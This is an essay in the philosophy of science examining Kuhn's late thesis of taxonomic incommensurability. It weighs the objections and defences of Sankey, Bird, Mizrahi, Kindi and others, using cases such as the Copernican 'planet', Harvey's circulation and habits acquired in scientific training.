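The planets are the hardest case for Wang. All seven bodies exist, and Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers agree on what it is for one body to travel around another, so the sentence has everything it needs to be false. Wang could answer that the sentence presupposes that the seven bodies form a genuine kind, but the Copernican can state that presupposition and call it false. Truth-value gaps are more plausible where a term refers to nothing, as "phlogiston" often did, than where two kinds overlap, which is the situation Kuhn's no-overlap principle covers.

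Even a real truth-value gap does not prevent comparison. Speakers can say in a metalanguage that a sentence is neither true nor false, and explain why. Wang explains the gap about simultaneity by saying that under relativity theory there is no absolute order of time. Newton held that there is one. The two theories therefore conflict directly over a presupposition of claims about simultaneity, even if they don't conflict over the claims themselves.

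The medical example shows a limit on Sankey's method, related to his concession that people can learn some vocabulary only within a theory. If English has no independent way of saying what yin is, the Western physician has to learn the term before she can judge the sentence. Sankey allows a metalanguage to include the special vocabularies under discussion, so she can then use the term to explain why she does or does not believe in yin. Until she learns it, her inability to assign a truth value reflects her lack of knowledge and does not show that the sentence has no truth value.

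Wang also separates lexicons more sharply than Kuhn did. Wang concludes that unmatchable lexicons give access to entirely separate sets of possible worlds, but quotes a passage in which Kuhn wrote that these sets are "largely but never entirely overlapping". On Kuhn's version, most sentences can keep their truth values in both lexicons.

### Whether later theories are closer to the truth

If people can assign truth values across lexicons, being unable to express one theory's claims in the other's lexicon does not by itself rule out comparing the two for closeness to the truth. Sankey argues that when two untranslatable theories refer to the same things, one may assert more truths about them than the other. But counting truths requires deciding what to count, and when the theories' kinds partly overlap, which theory asserts more truths can depend on that decision.

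Suppose the miners want to know which of their four ores crack in a fire. Northern theory says that greystone (A and B) cracks and that the other northern kind (C and D) does not. Southern theory says that A cracks, redstone (B and C) does not, and D does. Trials then show that A and C crack while B and D stay whole. Northern theory is right about A and D, and southern theory is right about A and B. Counting a theory as right about a kind only if it is right about every ore in that kind gives these scores:

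| What one counts | Northern theory | Southern theory | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern kinds: {A, B}, {C, D} | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Southern |
| Southern kinds: {A}, {B, C}, {D} | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Northern |
| Single ores: A, B, C, D | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Neither |

The miners can all agree on what happened to each ore, so they have a common language and access to the facts, but they have no agreed unit. Even counting single ores, which looks neutral because it uses the common refinement, involves a choice, since it gives a rare ore the same weight as a common one. Kuhn's doubt about a shared measure therefore has some basis, though untranslatability alone does not provide it.

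When one theory is right about everything another is right about, and about more besides, it comes out ahead whatever unit we use to count the cases. On the question of which heavenly body travels around which, Ptolemy was right about the Moon, while Copernicus was right about the Moon and the six planets on his list. Copernicus was therefore closer to the truth on that question by any such count, even though the extension of "planet" had changed.

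A theory seldom improves on its predecessor in every respect, and Kuhn preferred accounts of progress that do not require ranking theories by truth. Bird attributes to him the view that science progresses by getting better at solving puzzles. Marcum (2015), in *The evolving notion and role of Kuhn's incommensurability thesis*, describes a later addition, in which science progresses by dividing into more specialties and incommensurability keeps their lexicons apart. Kuhn compared this to the way biological species form. He thought that when kind terms overlap within a community, either one term displaces the other or the community divides.

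Kuhn was less alone than he assumed in viewing theories as instruments. Mayoral de Lucas quotes a 1962 letter in which Carnap told Kuhn that he too had come to see his work as the gradual improvement of an instrument, with no ideal system as its goal. Kuhn took this for politeness and apparently recognised the agreement only decades later. Carnap reached this position without a thesis about kind terms, which suggests that Kuhn's view of progress does not depend on taxonomic incommensurability.

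The view also allows for progress towards truth. A theory may solve more puzzles because more of its claims are true. Kuhn held that scientists are not entitled to infer this, but that is a sceptical claim about evidence and needs a separate argument.

### Scepticism and rival theories

Many readers have supposed that incommensurability supports scepticism about the truth of theories. They reason that if scientists cannot rationally compare two theories, they cannot know that the one they prefer is better, and so cannot know that it is true. Bird replies that the argument's first step is false, because untranslatability does not make theories incomparable. Kuhn was a sceptic about the truth of theories, but his scepticism does not follow from his late thesis of incommensurability.

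Bird then looks for a connection in the opposite direction. He begins with constructive empiricism, the view of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen that science aims at theories whose observable consequences are true, and not at theories that are true throughout. Bird takes it to include the claim that every theory has an incompatible rival with exactly the same observable consequences. Nobody need have thought of the rival. Bird himself rejects constructive empiricism, but he asks what such rivals would have to be like if they existed:

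1. Suppose that A and B are incompatible theories with the same observable consequences, and that neither contains idle parts that contribute nothing to its predictions.
2. If they differed only in the value of a constant, such as Planck's constant in quantum theory, accurate enough experiments could distinguish them. They would not be empirically equivalent after all.
3. If they connected the same quantities by different equations, there would be two possibilities. Either the equations always agree, and A and B are really one theory, as the matrix and wave versions of quantum mechanics turned out to be, or they sometimes disagree, and their observable consequences differ, however slightly.
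4. We should therefore expect A and B to posit different kinds or quantities.
5. Suppose that someone could translate both into a common language with a single taxonomy. The translations would still be empirically equivalent, but they would share a taxonomy, contrary to step 4.
6. We should therefore expect A and B to be taxonomically incommensurable.

Bird illustrates step 4 with a man, Arthur, who seems to see a yellow narcissus in a yellow room. The obvious hypothesis is that there is such a flower in front of him. A hypothesis that makes the flower white no longer predicts his experience unless it adds something, such as that Arthur has jaundice. A rival that predicts exactly the same experiences, however far one extends them, has to differ more drastically, for example by making Arthur a brain in a vat whose sensations are all produced by a computer.

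The condition about idle parts is essential. Van Fraassen's example is a set of versions of Newton's mechanics that assign different absolute velocities to the centre of mass of the universe. They differ only in that number, and no observation could distinguish them, so they look like a counterexample to step 2. Bird answers that the velocity plays no part in any prediction and can be removed. This answer works here, but if the only evidence that part of a theory is idle is that changing it makes no observable difference, the condition guarantees steps 2 and 3 instead of supporting them.

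Step 5 has a more serious problem, because it equates sharing a language with positing the same kinds. The flower hypothesis and the vat hypothesis posit different kinds, but Bird states both in English. English speakers can use "narcissus", "brain" and "computer" together as kind terms without breaking the no-overlap principle. The argument up to step 4 supports a difference in kinds, which often makes some terms of one theory untranslatable into the other. Losing "tulip" also produces this weak relation. To establish Kuhn's stronger relation, Bird would have to show that the kinds of the two theories cross.

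Bird connects his result with Hacking's reading of Kuhn as a nominalist, for whom classifications reflect our naming practices and not real divisions in nature. In the version Bird attributes to Kuhn, nature may contain real kinds, but we cannot know which they are. Rival theories with the same observable consequences would support this doubt, since no observation could favour one theory's kinds over the other's. Untranslatability alone does not support it, because theories that cannot be translated into each other can still be tested against each other. Bird allows that Newton's and Einstein's mechanics may be untranslatable in this way, but their observable consequences differ, so astronomers could use Mercury's orbit to choose between them.

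## Whether history shows a distinct kind of change

Bird's argument concerns possible rival theories, whether or not anyone has thought of them. To answer the demarcation charge, that nothing distinguishes revolutionary changes from other changes, a defender of Kuhn needs actual historical changes that ordinary revision does not explain. Kuhn believed he had found one in 1947 while reading Aristotle's *Physics*, fifteen years before he first used the word "incommensurable" in print.

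### Kuhn's reading of Aristotle

Kuhn was then a graduate student in physics at Harvard, where James Conant had invited him to help teach a general science course. According to *What Did Aristotle Teach Kuhn?*, he was preparing lectures on the origins of seventeenth-century mechanics. He wanted to know how much mechanics the Aristotelians had known, and how much they had left for Galileo and Newton to discover. They seemed to have known very little, and much of what they said about motion seemed plainly wrong. This puzzled him, because scholars had taken Aristotle's physics seriously for centuries.

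Kuhn recalled that the text then made sense all at once. He had been reading "motion", the usual translation of the Greek *kinesis*, as change of place. Aristotle meant change in general, including a child's growth as well as a stone's fall. Kuhn concluded that Aristotle treated qualities as the basic ingredients of the world, and a body's position as one of its qualities. On this view, a falling stone changes its state, much as a sick person does in recovering. For Newton, motion in a straight line at constant speed is a state, which continues until a force alters it.

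The word *kinesis* does not by itself provide a case of crossing kinds. Change of place is one sort of *kinesis*, so the modern kind lies inside the ancient one. The kinds do cross if one compares Aristotle's changes with the states that, for Newton, need no force to continue:

- growth is a change but not a force-free state;
- rest is a force-free state but not a change;
- steady motion in a straight line is both.

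In Kuhn's first example, an Aristotelian expects steady motion to need a cause for as long as it lasts, while a Newtonian expects it to continue without one. These conflicting expectations give the example the structure that Kuhn described more than forty years later with the no-overlap principle.

### An experience and its explanation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, following Kuhn, that he "discovered" incommensurability in this way. Sankey objects that there was no phenomenon to discover. In 1947, he argues, Kuhn understood a text after first failing to. This is common in social life, where people often take a word in a sense the speaker did not intend. Incommensurability is only the explanation Kuhn proposed for the event.

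For example, someone who reads an instruction to "corn" a piece of beef in an old cookbook may wonder how maize is involved. The instruction makes sense once she learns that to corn meat is to salt it. Her experience resembles Kuhn's, but a one-word translation resolves her confusion.

Kuhn did report something the recipe lacks. He advised students to start with the passages that seem absurd and ask how a sensible person could have written them. Once those make sense, he said, more central passages that the reader thought she had understood will turn out to mean something different too. This suggests that she has to relearn several connected terms together, as the late thesis predicts. But a newcomer to bridge also has to learn "trick", "trump" and "suit" together, and that involves no scientific revolution.

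Kuhn's testimony has other limits. He first published a full account of the experience in 1977, thirty years afterwards, when he already had a theory for it to illustrate. He also went straight from Newton's physics to a text some two thousand years older. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi points out in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis* (2015) that Newton was arguing against Descartes, since scientists of Newton's time had already abandoned Aristotle's physics. A historian may therefore have to cross in one step a gap that scientists crossed in several smaller ones.

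Marcum, in *What's the Support for Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis?* (2015), holds that the historian's experience of discovery supports the thesis as well as argument does, and that argument may not be the most persuasive support. Mizrahi (2015), in *A Reply to James Marcum's "What's the Support for Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis?"*, answers that the French physicist René Blondlot had such an experience with N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist. Kuhn's experience gave him a good reason to look for crossing kinds in Aristotle, but it can't replace the evidence that they are there.

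### Mizrahi's challenge

Mizrahi's main question is what argument supports taxonomic incommensurability. He finds no valid deductive argument and no strong inductive one. The deductive argument he considers runs as follows:

1. If competing theories were taxonomically commensurable, their terms would refer to the same things in both.
2. Their terms do not. "Mass" changed its reference between Newton and Einstein, and chemists dropped "phlogiston" altogether.
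3. So competing theories are taxonomically incommensurable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, although Mizrahi describes the problem as one of validity. His examples count against premise 1 instead. "Kid" refers to a young goat in zoology and to a child in everyday speech, yet the two classifications are compatible. Designers of tablet computers dropped the term "WIMP" (the windows, icons, menus and pointer of a desktop screen), although tablets and desktops work on the same principles of computing. A term can therefore change its reference or fall out of use without making two taxonomies incommensurable.

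These examples don't affect Kuhn's argument from the no-overlap principle. No young goat is a child, so the two kinds share no members, and anyone can use both. Mizrahi also doubts the principle itself, because "puppy" and "dog" overlap without being related as species and genus. But the principle allows one kind to contain another, and every puppy is a dog.

Phlogiston is a more serious example. Metals gain weight when heating turns them into a powdery calx, which was awkward for the German chemist Georg Stahl's theory that they lose phlogiston. Mizrahi suggests that Stahl's followers could have added oxygen to the theory and said that the metal loses phlogiston and gains oxygen. So chemists could have borrowed a new kind even in one of Kuhn's favourite cases. But they could not have borrowed all of Lavoisier's classification. He counted metals as elements, whereas for Stahl they were compounds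 of calx and phlogiston, and they would still have contained phlogiston in the combined theory.

### Harvey and the circulation of the blood

Mizrahi objects to the inductive argument that Kuhn generalised from a few selected cases and neglected the life sciences. As contrary evidence, he offers the history of anastomoses, or connections between blood vessels. The Greek physician Galen thought that the veins and arteries formed two systems, and that blood passed between them through pores in the wall dividing the heart. The anatomist Andreas Vesalius reported in 1543 and again in 1555 that he could find no pore that went through the wall. In 1559, Realdo Colombo described a route for blood through the lungs.

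When the English physician William Harvey argued that blood circulates, he needed a way for it to pass from the arteries to the veins, but he denied that anyone had seen the anastomoses (connections between the two) that Galen's theory required. After Harvey's death, Marcello Malpighi used a microscope to find connections between arteries and veins in the lungs of frogs. Mizrahi concludes that anatomists kept working on the same problems and dropped an old concept for a time before adding it to the new theory. Kuhn's thesis would lead us to expect replacement instead.

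In a footnote, Mizrahi mentions a second episode that he thinks also goes against the thesis, the change from Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift to plate tectonics. He uses the two episodes to show that the conclusion depends on which cases one picks, and does not claim that either refutes Kuhn.

Commentators disagree about how to classify Harvey's work. Patton (2015), in *Incommensurability and the Bonfire of the Meta-Theories*, thinks anatomists solved a puzzle without giving up their paradigm, the shared model that guided their research. Marcum thinks Harvey started a revolution by merging Galen's two systems into one. Mizrahi (2015), in *A Reply to Patton's "Incommensurability and the Bonfire of the Meta-Theories"*, holds that the change from seeing the heart as a furnace to seeing it as a pump is a paradigm shift if anything is. Mizrahi reasonably infers that a case that can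 be read so differently cannot settle the matter for either side.

Kuhn's own criterion gives a clearer result. Colombo wrote that blood leaves the heart for the lungs through the "artery-like vein" and returns through the "vein-like artery". Anatomists now call the first vessel the pulmonary artery and the second the pulmonary vein. The membership of the kind "vein" therefore changed:

- older usage: the veins of the body and the vessel that takes blood to the lungs;
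- modern usage: the veins of the body and the vessels that bring blood back from the lungs.

These kinds cut across each other and came with conflicting expectations. Galen's followers expected the veins of the body to carry nourishing blood outward, while Harvey expected them to return blood to the heart. Mizrahi's example of continuity therefore includes the sort of change that Kuhn's late thesis describes.

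The old names also count against Kuhn. The "artery-like vein" was classed with the veins but had the thick wall of an artery, so its name recorded a resemblance across kinds. Anatomists used the name without confusion, and Colombo could use it to state a theory that Galen would have rejected. Such crossing of kinds does not seem to have prevented anyone from stating or comparing the two theories.

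### An explanation or a model

Patton replies to Mizrahi that Kuhn never argued by generalising from examples. He defined a paradigm shift as a change in which persistent anomalies cause a crisis and scientists give up their old rules for solving problems, then used the definition to identify cases. In her view, he was proposing an explanation of those cases, so an episode that does not fit the definition is not a counterexample. Critics can still argue that Kuhn's own examples fail, but to refute him conclusively they would have to show that history contains no significant, persuasive examples.

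This is a fair defence of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. It supports the late thesis less, because Patton concedes that Kuhn later extended incommensurability beyond the cases that justified it. She considers it unjustified as a general claim about how people use language in different contexts.

Mizrahi asks what incommensurability is supposed to explain, what the competing explanations are, and why it is better than them. He thinks incommensurability is a mark of revolutions but does not explain them. Sankey's account of Kuhn's experience of reading Aristotle suggests possible answers to the first two questions. Incommensurability would explain why a competent reader misunderstood Aristotle, and the competing explanation would be an ordinary misreading. Kuhn's explanation is better only if the misunderstanding had features that ordinary misreadings lack.

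Vasso Kindi, a Greek philosopher of science, rejects both Mizrahi's and Patton's readings. According to Kindi (2015), in *The Role of Evidence in Judging Kuhn's Model*, Kuhn offered a philosophical model and not an empirical hypothesis. Continuities and discontinuities in the historical record therefore count neither for nor against it. She points out that Kuhn considered the possibility that new theories merely supplement old ones, and rejected it mainly on grounds of principle:

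1. An anomaly is something that goes against what scientists expect under the existing paradigm.
2. A successful new theory makes the anomaly normal, so some of its predictions must differ from the old theory's.
3. Scientists therefore cannot derive one theory from the other, and the new theory has to displace the old one.

Kuhn also considered protecting the old theory by restricting it to phenomena that scientists had already observed. He thought this would end research, because scientists make progress by extending a theory to new cases.

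The argument from anomaly shows that two theories conflict, but not that their taxonomies differ. A black swan is an anomaly for anyone who expects all swans to be white, yet accepting it leaves the kind "swan" unchanged. If the argument showed that two theories were incommensurable, it would also show that any corrected generalisation was incommensurable with the original.

Norwood Russell Hanson complained in 1965 that Kuhn wavered between a historical claim that might be false and a set of definitions that nothing could falsify. Kindi, in *The Kuhnian Straw Man* (2018), answers with a third possibility, that Kuhn's model can serve as what Wittgenstein called an "object of comparison", which people hold up against the facts to bring out certain features. Kuhn wanted readers to notice the diversity of scientific practice, which the textbook image of steady accumulation had hidden.

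Kindi's reading fits some of Kuhn's remarks. Kuhn warned that anyone with a theory to confirm can write history that confirms it. When an audience member asked whether he had found incommensurability in his research on the origins of quantum theory, he realised he had not thought about it, and he decided only later that he had found it.

But a model that no evidence can count against does not show that revolutions differ from ordinary revisions. A definition can sort possible cases without evidence. The no-overlap principle, for instance, separates a change like that of "planet" from the subdivision of the chelicerates, whether or not either happened. Only evidence can show that a particular change has the defined structure, and that changes with this structure coincide with scientific revolutions. Kuhn accepted at least part of this, since he said that telling normal from revolutionary episodes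 takes close historical study.

Kindi's defence also widens the thesis. She says utilitarianism and Darwin's theory of evolution are incommensurable because both concern human beings but their taxonomies do not match, even though one person can accept both. She adds that revolutions, as Kuhn understood them, are frequent and may affect fewer than twenty-five people. Mizrahi (2018), in *The (Lack of) Evidence for the Kuhnian Image of Science*, observes that if Kindi is right, Kuhn's view has no inductive support, which is what he had argued. Her reading protects Kuhn from Mizrahi's counterexamples, but if mismatched taxonomies are as common as she suggests, they cannot be what distinguishes a revolution from ordinary change.

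### What a decisive case would need

Later defenders have looked for better examples. The philosopher Yafeng Shan proposed the early development of genetics, in which Gregor Mendel introduced new problems and concepts for studying inheritance. Prelević (2019), in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, doubts that biologists needed a paradigm shift to see the merits of Mendel's work. Darwin told Alfred Russel Wallace in 1866 that he had crossed two differently coloured varieties of sweet pea and got both varieties, with nothing in between. This was evidence against the theory that offspring blend their parents' characteristics, and Darwin could recognise it with the concepts he already had.

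Prelević concludes that nobody has found a good example. But he is looking mainly for theories that scientists cannot compare in any respect, as Kuhn's early talk of "different worlds" seems to require. The late thesis needs something more modest. A decisive case for it would have to meet three conditions:

- **Crossing kinds.** Scientists' own lists, samples or classifications show that the old and new kinds cross.
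- **Incompatible expectations.** Scientists relied on both kinds for predictions, and the predictions conflicted for things that belonged to both.
- **Failed enrichment.** Papers, letters or notebooks show that scientists tried to add the new kind to their existing vocabulary as a working kind term, and could not do so without giving up or changing an old one.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. It requires evidence that someone understood both kinds and had a reason to keep both, but found that using them together led to contradictions. A historian's difficulty in understanding an old text is not enough, and neither is a scientist's refusal to adopt a new term, since she may have thought the new theory false.

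| Change | Do the kinds cross? | Do expectations conflict? | Evidence that enrichment failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's changes and Newton's force-free states | Yes | Yes | Kuhn's experience as a reader |
| Ptolemaic and Copernican "planet" | Yes | Yes | Kuhn's argument from the no-overlap principle |
| Older and modern "vein" | Yes | Yes | None, and "artery-like vein" suggests that anatomists could cope with the overlap |
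| The two meanings of "kid" | No | No | None |

A case that met all three conditions would not show that such changes occur only in revolutions. Historians would also have to look for the same pattern in periods of normal science. They have reason to expect at least crossing kinds there, because McDonough gives examples of overlapping kinds within a single science. If scientists in those periods also tried and failed to combine crossing kinds, the pattern would be real but would not distinguish revolutions from ordinary revision.

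## Trained habits as the source of the difficulty

Kuhn's difficulty understanding Aristotle was real, even if no historical case meets all three conditions for a decisive example. Bird takes such difficulty seriously, but he thinks it comes from habits of thought that scientists acquire in training, and that untranslatability explains little of it. He thinks Kuhn had the beginnings of this explanation in 1962 and then abandoned it for theories of meaning.

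### Bird's diagnosis of the late Kuhn

In *Kuhn's Wrong Turning* (2002), Bird argued that Kuhn, despite his influence, left no distinctively Kuhnian legacy because his thought developed in the opposite direction to everyone else's. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* drew on experimental psychology. Most philosophers of the 1960s ignored or dismissed such work because, as Bird explains in *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?* (2012), they did not expect experiments to support philosophical conclusions. Many philosophers have since become naturalists, who do accept such support. Kuhn, however, came to rely on the philosophy of language, and in 1991 he said that many of his central conclusions "can be derived instead from first principles".

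*Bird, Kuhn and positivism*, a reply to Bird, defends the later Kuhn. It argues that Kuhn's interest in psychology may have been a liability, and that he was right to avoid theories that treat meaning as almost entirely a matter of reference, because they lead to scepticism about meaning. It adds that the naturalism Bird prefers is itself too close to positivism. These points support Kuhn's choice of a theory of meaning, but Bird also doubts that any theory of meaning can explain why scientists misunderstand each other.

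In his 2012 paper, Bird raises this doubt against philosophers who use psychology to support the late Kuhn. Andersen, Barker and Chen (1996) drew on research into concepts to defend Kuhn's mature position. In the version Bird discusses, a concept is a structure of attributes and their possible values. For example, one classification of birds uses beak shape and foot type. Water birds have round beaks and webbed feet, and land birds have pointed beaks and clawed feet. The South American screamer has a pointed beak and webbed feet, so it seems to belong to both groups, which the no-overlap principle forbids. To include it, ornithologists must reform the classification by adding attributes such as plumage. Andersen, Barker and Chen regard such changes as the mark of a scientific revolution.

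Bird accepts that some revolutions fit this description but denies that all do. Physicians long blamed stomach ulcers mainly on excess acid, which stress could bring on. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium, *H. pylori*, causes 90 per cent of them. This moved ulcers from one existing category of disease to another without changing the categories, yet many physicians fiercely resisted it. A defender could reply that every belief about ulcers is part of the concept of an ulcer, so the concept did change. Bird answers that any change of belief would then count as conceptual change, and we would learn little about revolutions from the theory. He calls the undue emphasis on concepts a "hangover" from when analytic philosophers thought all philosophical problems were about language.

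### How training produces misunderstanding

Bird set out his alternative in *Incommensurability Naturalized* (2008), a chapter of *Rethinking Scientific Change and Theory Comparison*, which Soler, Sankey and Hoyningen-Huene edited. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Science students learn from exemplars, which are standard problems with accepted solutions, and from exercises that resemble them.
2. Practice turns conscious reasoning into habit. Students come to see at once which familiar problem a new one resembles, and what follows from the resemblance.
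3. People who learn from different exemplars acquire different habits, so different solutions seem obvious to them.
4. They also use these habits to judge whether a proposed solution is a good one.
5. When they write for colleagues, they leave out the steps that habit supplies. A reader with other habits finds gaps in the reasoning.

Bird's example is a flat plate, hinged along one edge, that swings in a stream of fluid. If θ is the angle between the plate and the direction of flow, the plate moves according to

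d²θ/dt² = −k² sin θ,

where t is time and k is a constant. For small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ, so the equation becomes d²θ/dt² = −k²θ. One solution is θ = θₘₐₓ sin(kt), a regular swing to and fro. A student who has worked on pendulums can write down this last formula immediately, because the diagram looks like a pendulum turned on its side.

A reader without this training could learn what every symbol means from a glossary and still not see why each line follows from the one before. Bird gives a similar example from cooking. A recipe that begins with breaking two eggs into a bowl does not tell the cook to leave out the shells, and a cook who did not know to do so would not learn it from a definition of "egg".

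Writers cannot always fill such gaps. Some learned an inference by copying a teacher and never had the missing premise in mind, so they have to work it out rather than recall it. Parents face the same task when a small child asks why something obvious is true.

One objection is that habits may help scientists find a solution without affecting how they test it. Two chemists might reach a hypothesis by different analogies and then apply the same test. Bird replies that any scientific paper depends on many unstated assumptions about theory, mathematics and apparatus, which readers supply from their training. Habits can therefore affect evaluation as well as discovery, but it doesn't follow that they usually lead to different verdicts, since scientists who trained differently still have much of their training in common.

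Bird also differs from the later Kuhn, who required the failure to run in both directions. In Bird's account, the rebels in a revolution usually learned the old science before they rejected it, so they understand its defenders better than its defenders understand them. Galileo could state his own assumptions openly. His opponents expected heavy bodies to fall faster than light ones, and thought an object dropped on a rotating Earth should appear to fall in an arc as the Earth left it behind. Such expectations can be so familiar that people don't recognise them as assumptions. Bird suggests that thought experiments help by exposing a contradiction within the habit.

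He separates incommensurability from ordinary disagreement in a similar way. In most scientific disputes, both sides understand the arguments and accept that they are relevant, but give them different weight. Where there is incommensurability, we should expect the two sides to disagree about what is relevant, or to find each other's reasoning incomprehensible.

By this test, the reaction to Marshall is weaker evidence than Bird suggests. Marshall's wife overheard people at a gastroenterology conference asking how the organisers could have put "such rubbish" on the programme. Many physicians believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, although bacteriologists knew this was false. But the physicians seem to have understood what Marshall was claiming. Their reaction may show that habit kept them from taking his evidence seriously, or merely that they were confident in a false belief.

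### What the experiments establish

The psychological findings Bird cites support some steps of his account better than others. In 1981 the psychologists Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser compared how undergraduates and graduate students classified physics problems. The undergraduates relied on diagrams and keywords, so they put problems about rotating disks in one group and problems about blocks and pulleys in another. Training had changed which problems looked alike to the graduate students, who grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy.

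Kevin Dunbar, another psychologist, studied scientists at work in four microbiology laboratories. The scientists used analogies constantly, mostly close ones. To design an experiment they might compare two genes of HIV, and to form a hypothesis they might compare HIV with Ebola. When a result surprised them, they first used close analogies to look for a fault in the method. They turned to more distant analogies only if the surprising results persisted after they changed the method.

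Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied how people apply the solution of one problem to another. In their best-known example, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once, and a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. Bird cites their 1983 finding that people solve such problems more effectively if they have extracted the general pattern than if they reason directly from a single story. This supports his view that repeated use of an example leaves people with an abstract pattern they can apply without thinking of the example.

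Kuhn had already cited Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman's work with trick playing cards, such as a red six of spades. People who saw the cards very briefly tended to report seeing ordinary ones. Their knowledge of what cards should look like led them into a mistake that someone who had never seen a pack would have no reason to make.

People can also be confident in their trained recognition and still be wrong. Bird compares scientists to art experts, who learn to recognise a painter's work through long study, and quotes the art historian Bendor Grosvenor on the limits of a quick look. The noted expert Max Friedländer described attributing a picture to Memling at a glance, but according to Grosvenor, only about half of his attributions are still accepted.

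Bird does not report the studies' sample sizes or effect sizes, but their design is a bigger limitation. Chi and colleagues compared people with more and less training in the same physics, whereas Bird's theory concerns people with equally good but different training. A direct test would be to teach two groups from different exemplars, let each read the other's solutions with every term explained, and measure how well they followed the reasoning. Bird knew of no such work on scientists from different fields who tackle the same problem, and he called the evidence from scientific practice "largely anecdotal". The experiments therefore make steps 1 and 2 plausible, while steps 3 to 5 remain a reasonable extrapolation.

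In a commentary on Bird's chapter, Hoyningen-Huene argues that Bird and more traditional readers of Kuhn disagree less than they appear to. Both sides accept that features of the human mind give rise to incommensurability. They differ about whether experiments or philosophical reflection can best reveal those features. Bird had suggested that the two approaches might be compatible, which Hoyningen-Huene welcomed as an exciting new possibility. If scientists' basic categories change in a revolution, as Kuhn thought, someone has to explain how training changes them, and Bird thinks only psychology can do that.

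### Learning Canasta after Panguingue

McDonough describes two card games that illustrate how a habit can cause mistakes when no word is in doubt. Panguingue and Canasta both belong to the rummy family, in which players collect sets of at least three cards, called melds. The two games allow different melds:

| Three cards | Panguingue | Canasta |
|---|---|---|
| Jack, seven and six of clubs | Allowed | Not allowed |
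| Fives of hearts, spades and diamonds | Allowed | Allowed |
| Two fives of hearts and a five of spades | Not allowed | Allowed |

The jack follows the seven in the first row because a Panguingue pack has no eights, nines or tens. Canasta does not allow sequences. In Panguingue, three fives must be all of one suit or all of different suits.

An experienced Panguingue player who takes up Canasta may hold on to the six and seven of clubs in the hope of a sequence, which a beginner who has just read the rules has no reason to do. McDonough expects the problem to be worse for a player who thinks of Canasta as a corrupt form of Panguingue. But he adds that the experienced player will learn faster overall, since most of the skills carry over. Likewise, he thinks someone who knows Galileo's physics has a head start on learning Descartes's, even though the differences between them can cause new mistakes.

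McDonough concludes that the difficulty need not involve translation. The table supports him more strongly than he notes. The melds of the two games overlap without either kind containing the other, just as the Ptolemaic and Copernican planets do. Yet the rules of both games translate easily into plain English, and a player who understands them perfectly can still make the mistake.

He adds that the games also differ in how players deal, score and finish a hand, and that old habits can cause trouble there too. If so, a mismatch between kinds is only one source of the difficulty.

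The analogy is limited because the rules of the game define which melds are illegal, and a player who makes one will soon hear an objection from someone at the table. Scientists have no rulebook for which habits a new problem calls for, so they may rely on an old habit for years before finding out that it doesn't suit the problem.

### Practice in the late thesis

McDowell would reject part of Bird's diagnosis. He argues that incommensurability in Kuhn's late work was still about scientific practice and never became a purely semantic thesis. On his reading, a scientific term gets its meaning from its use in solving particular problems, so readers of an old theory must find out which problems its vocabulary was meant to solve.

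McDowell's evidence includes Kuhn's criticism of a method for defining theoretical terms by their roles. The method, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, replaces a word such as "electron" with a description of what electrons do in the theory. Kuhn objected that working out what such a definition referred to in one passage would not help a reader with the next until she had seen the theory applied to a range of problems. McDowell adds that scientists use their terms with largely tacit know-how, which no definition captures.

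Kuhn's account of how students learn "force" and "mass" from examples also supports McDowell, because it appears in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, one of the main texts of the late thesis. Bird himself notes that Kuhn, in a paper written in 1981, listed changes in taxonomy as one feature of revolutions but thought a change of model, metaphor or analogy was probably the most consequential.

McDowell is therefore right that Kuhn never stopped writing about training. But in the late thesis, training mainly explains how people acquire a lexicon. Bird's criticism applies to Kuhn's argument that two lexicons cannot be combined, and that argument rests on the no-overlap principle, which contains nothing about habit.

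The two accounts can also complement each other. In the miners' case, the no-overlap principle picks out B as the ore on which northern and southern expectations may conflict. Bird's account explains why a northern miner, who learned the word "greystone" by handling A and B as one kind, might not notice that he is assuming B resists acid. If he learns to speak of "redstone in the southerners' sense", he will understand the southern classification, but he may still reach for B when he needs an acid-proof stone.

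### Difficulties that people overcome

People can overcome all these difficulties, as the card player does by learning Canasta and Kuhn did by learning to read Aristotle. A critic may conclude that the difficulties were only a delay in understanding, not incommensurability.

The sociologist of science Harry Collins rejects this conclusion. He argues that two groups are effectively incommensurable until someone notices that they need a translation and does the hard work of producing it. In the meantime, the barrier has the same practical effects as a permanent one. He traces the difficulty to tacit knowledge, which people pick up by spending time in a community. Some of this knowledge can later be put into words, but that doesn't help a group that hasn't yet done so.

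Collins gives an example that has little to do with vocabulary. Members of the public can read scientific papers and find them convincing, but they cannot tell which ones specialists consider worthless. Specialists share these judgements in conversation, and the papers they dismiss look much like any others.

Scientists who want to work across a boundary may spend years talking to the other group, or send one member to learn how that group talks and report back. This takes time and effort, so the difficulty matters to more people than translators. But the reader who wondered how maize gets into corned beef was also confused until she learned the word. Collins shows that a temporary difficulty can be real and hard to overcome, but this does not distinguish it from ordinary meaning change.

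### A difference of kind or of degree

It is more useful to classify a difficulty by what people need to overcome it. A change of meaning, as with "corn", stops causing trouble once a reader knows the new meaning, but a habit can persist even after a full explanation. A British visitor to France fully understands that cars drive on the right, and may still look the wrong way before crossing the road. In this respect, the difficulty Bird describes differs in kind from a simple change of meaning.

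The difficulty does not differ in kind from other effects of training. Bird's examples include physicists and biologists who study blood together. The biologists want the biochemical details, while the physicists apply general mathematical models of complex fluids. They may struggle to follow one another, although their background theories are consistent and no scientific revolution has taken place. Bird also explains resistance to new theories by how deeply a habit or belief is entrenched, and entrenchment comes in degrees. He expects it to be strongest in older scientists and in those who work at the centre of a field. Collins similarly finds incommensurability at every scale, from whole sciences down to small groups within them.

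Many changes of meaning fall between the case of "corn" and that of a trained habit. A newcomer to bridge can read definitions of "trick" and "trump" but needs to play a few hands before they help much. The Ptolemaic "planet" takes more practice, because the learner has to acquire a set of expectations along with the word.

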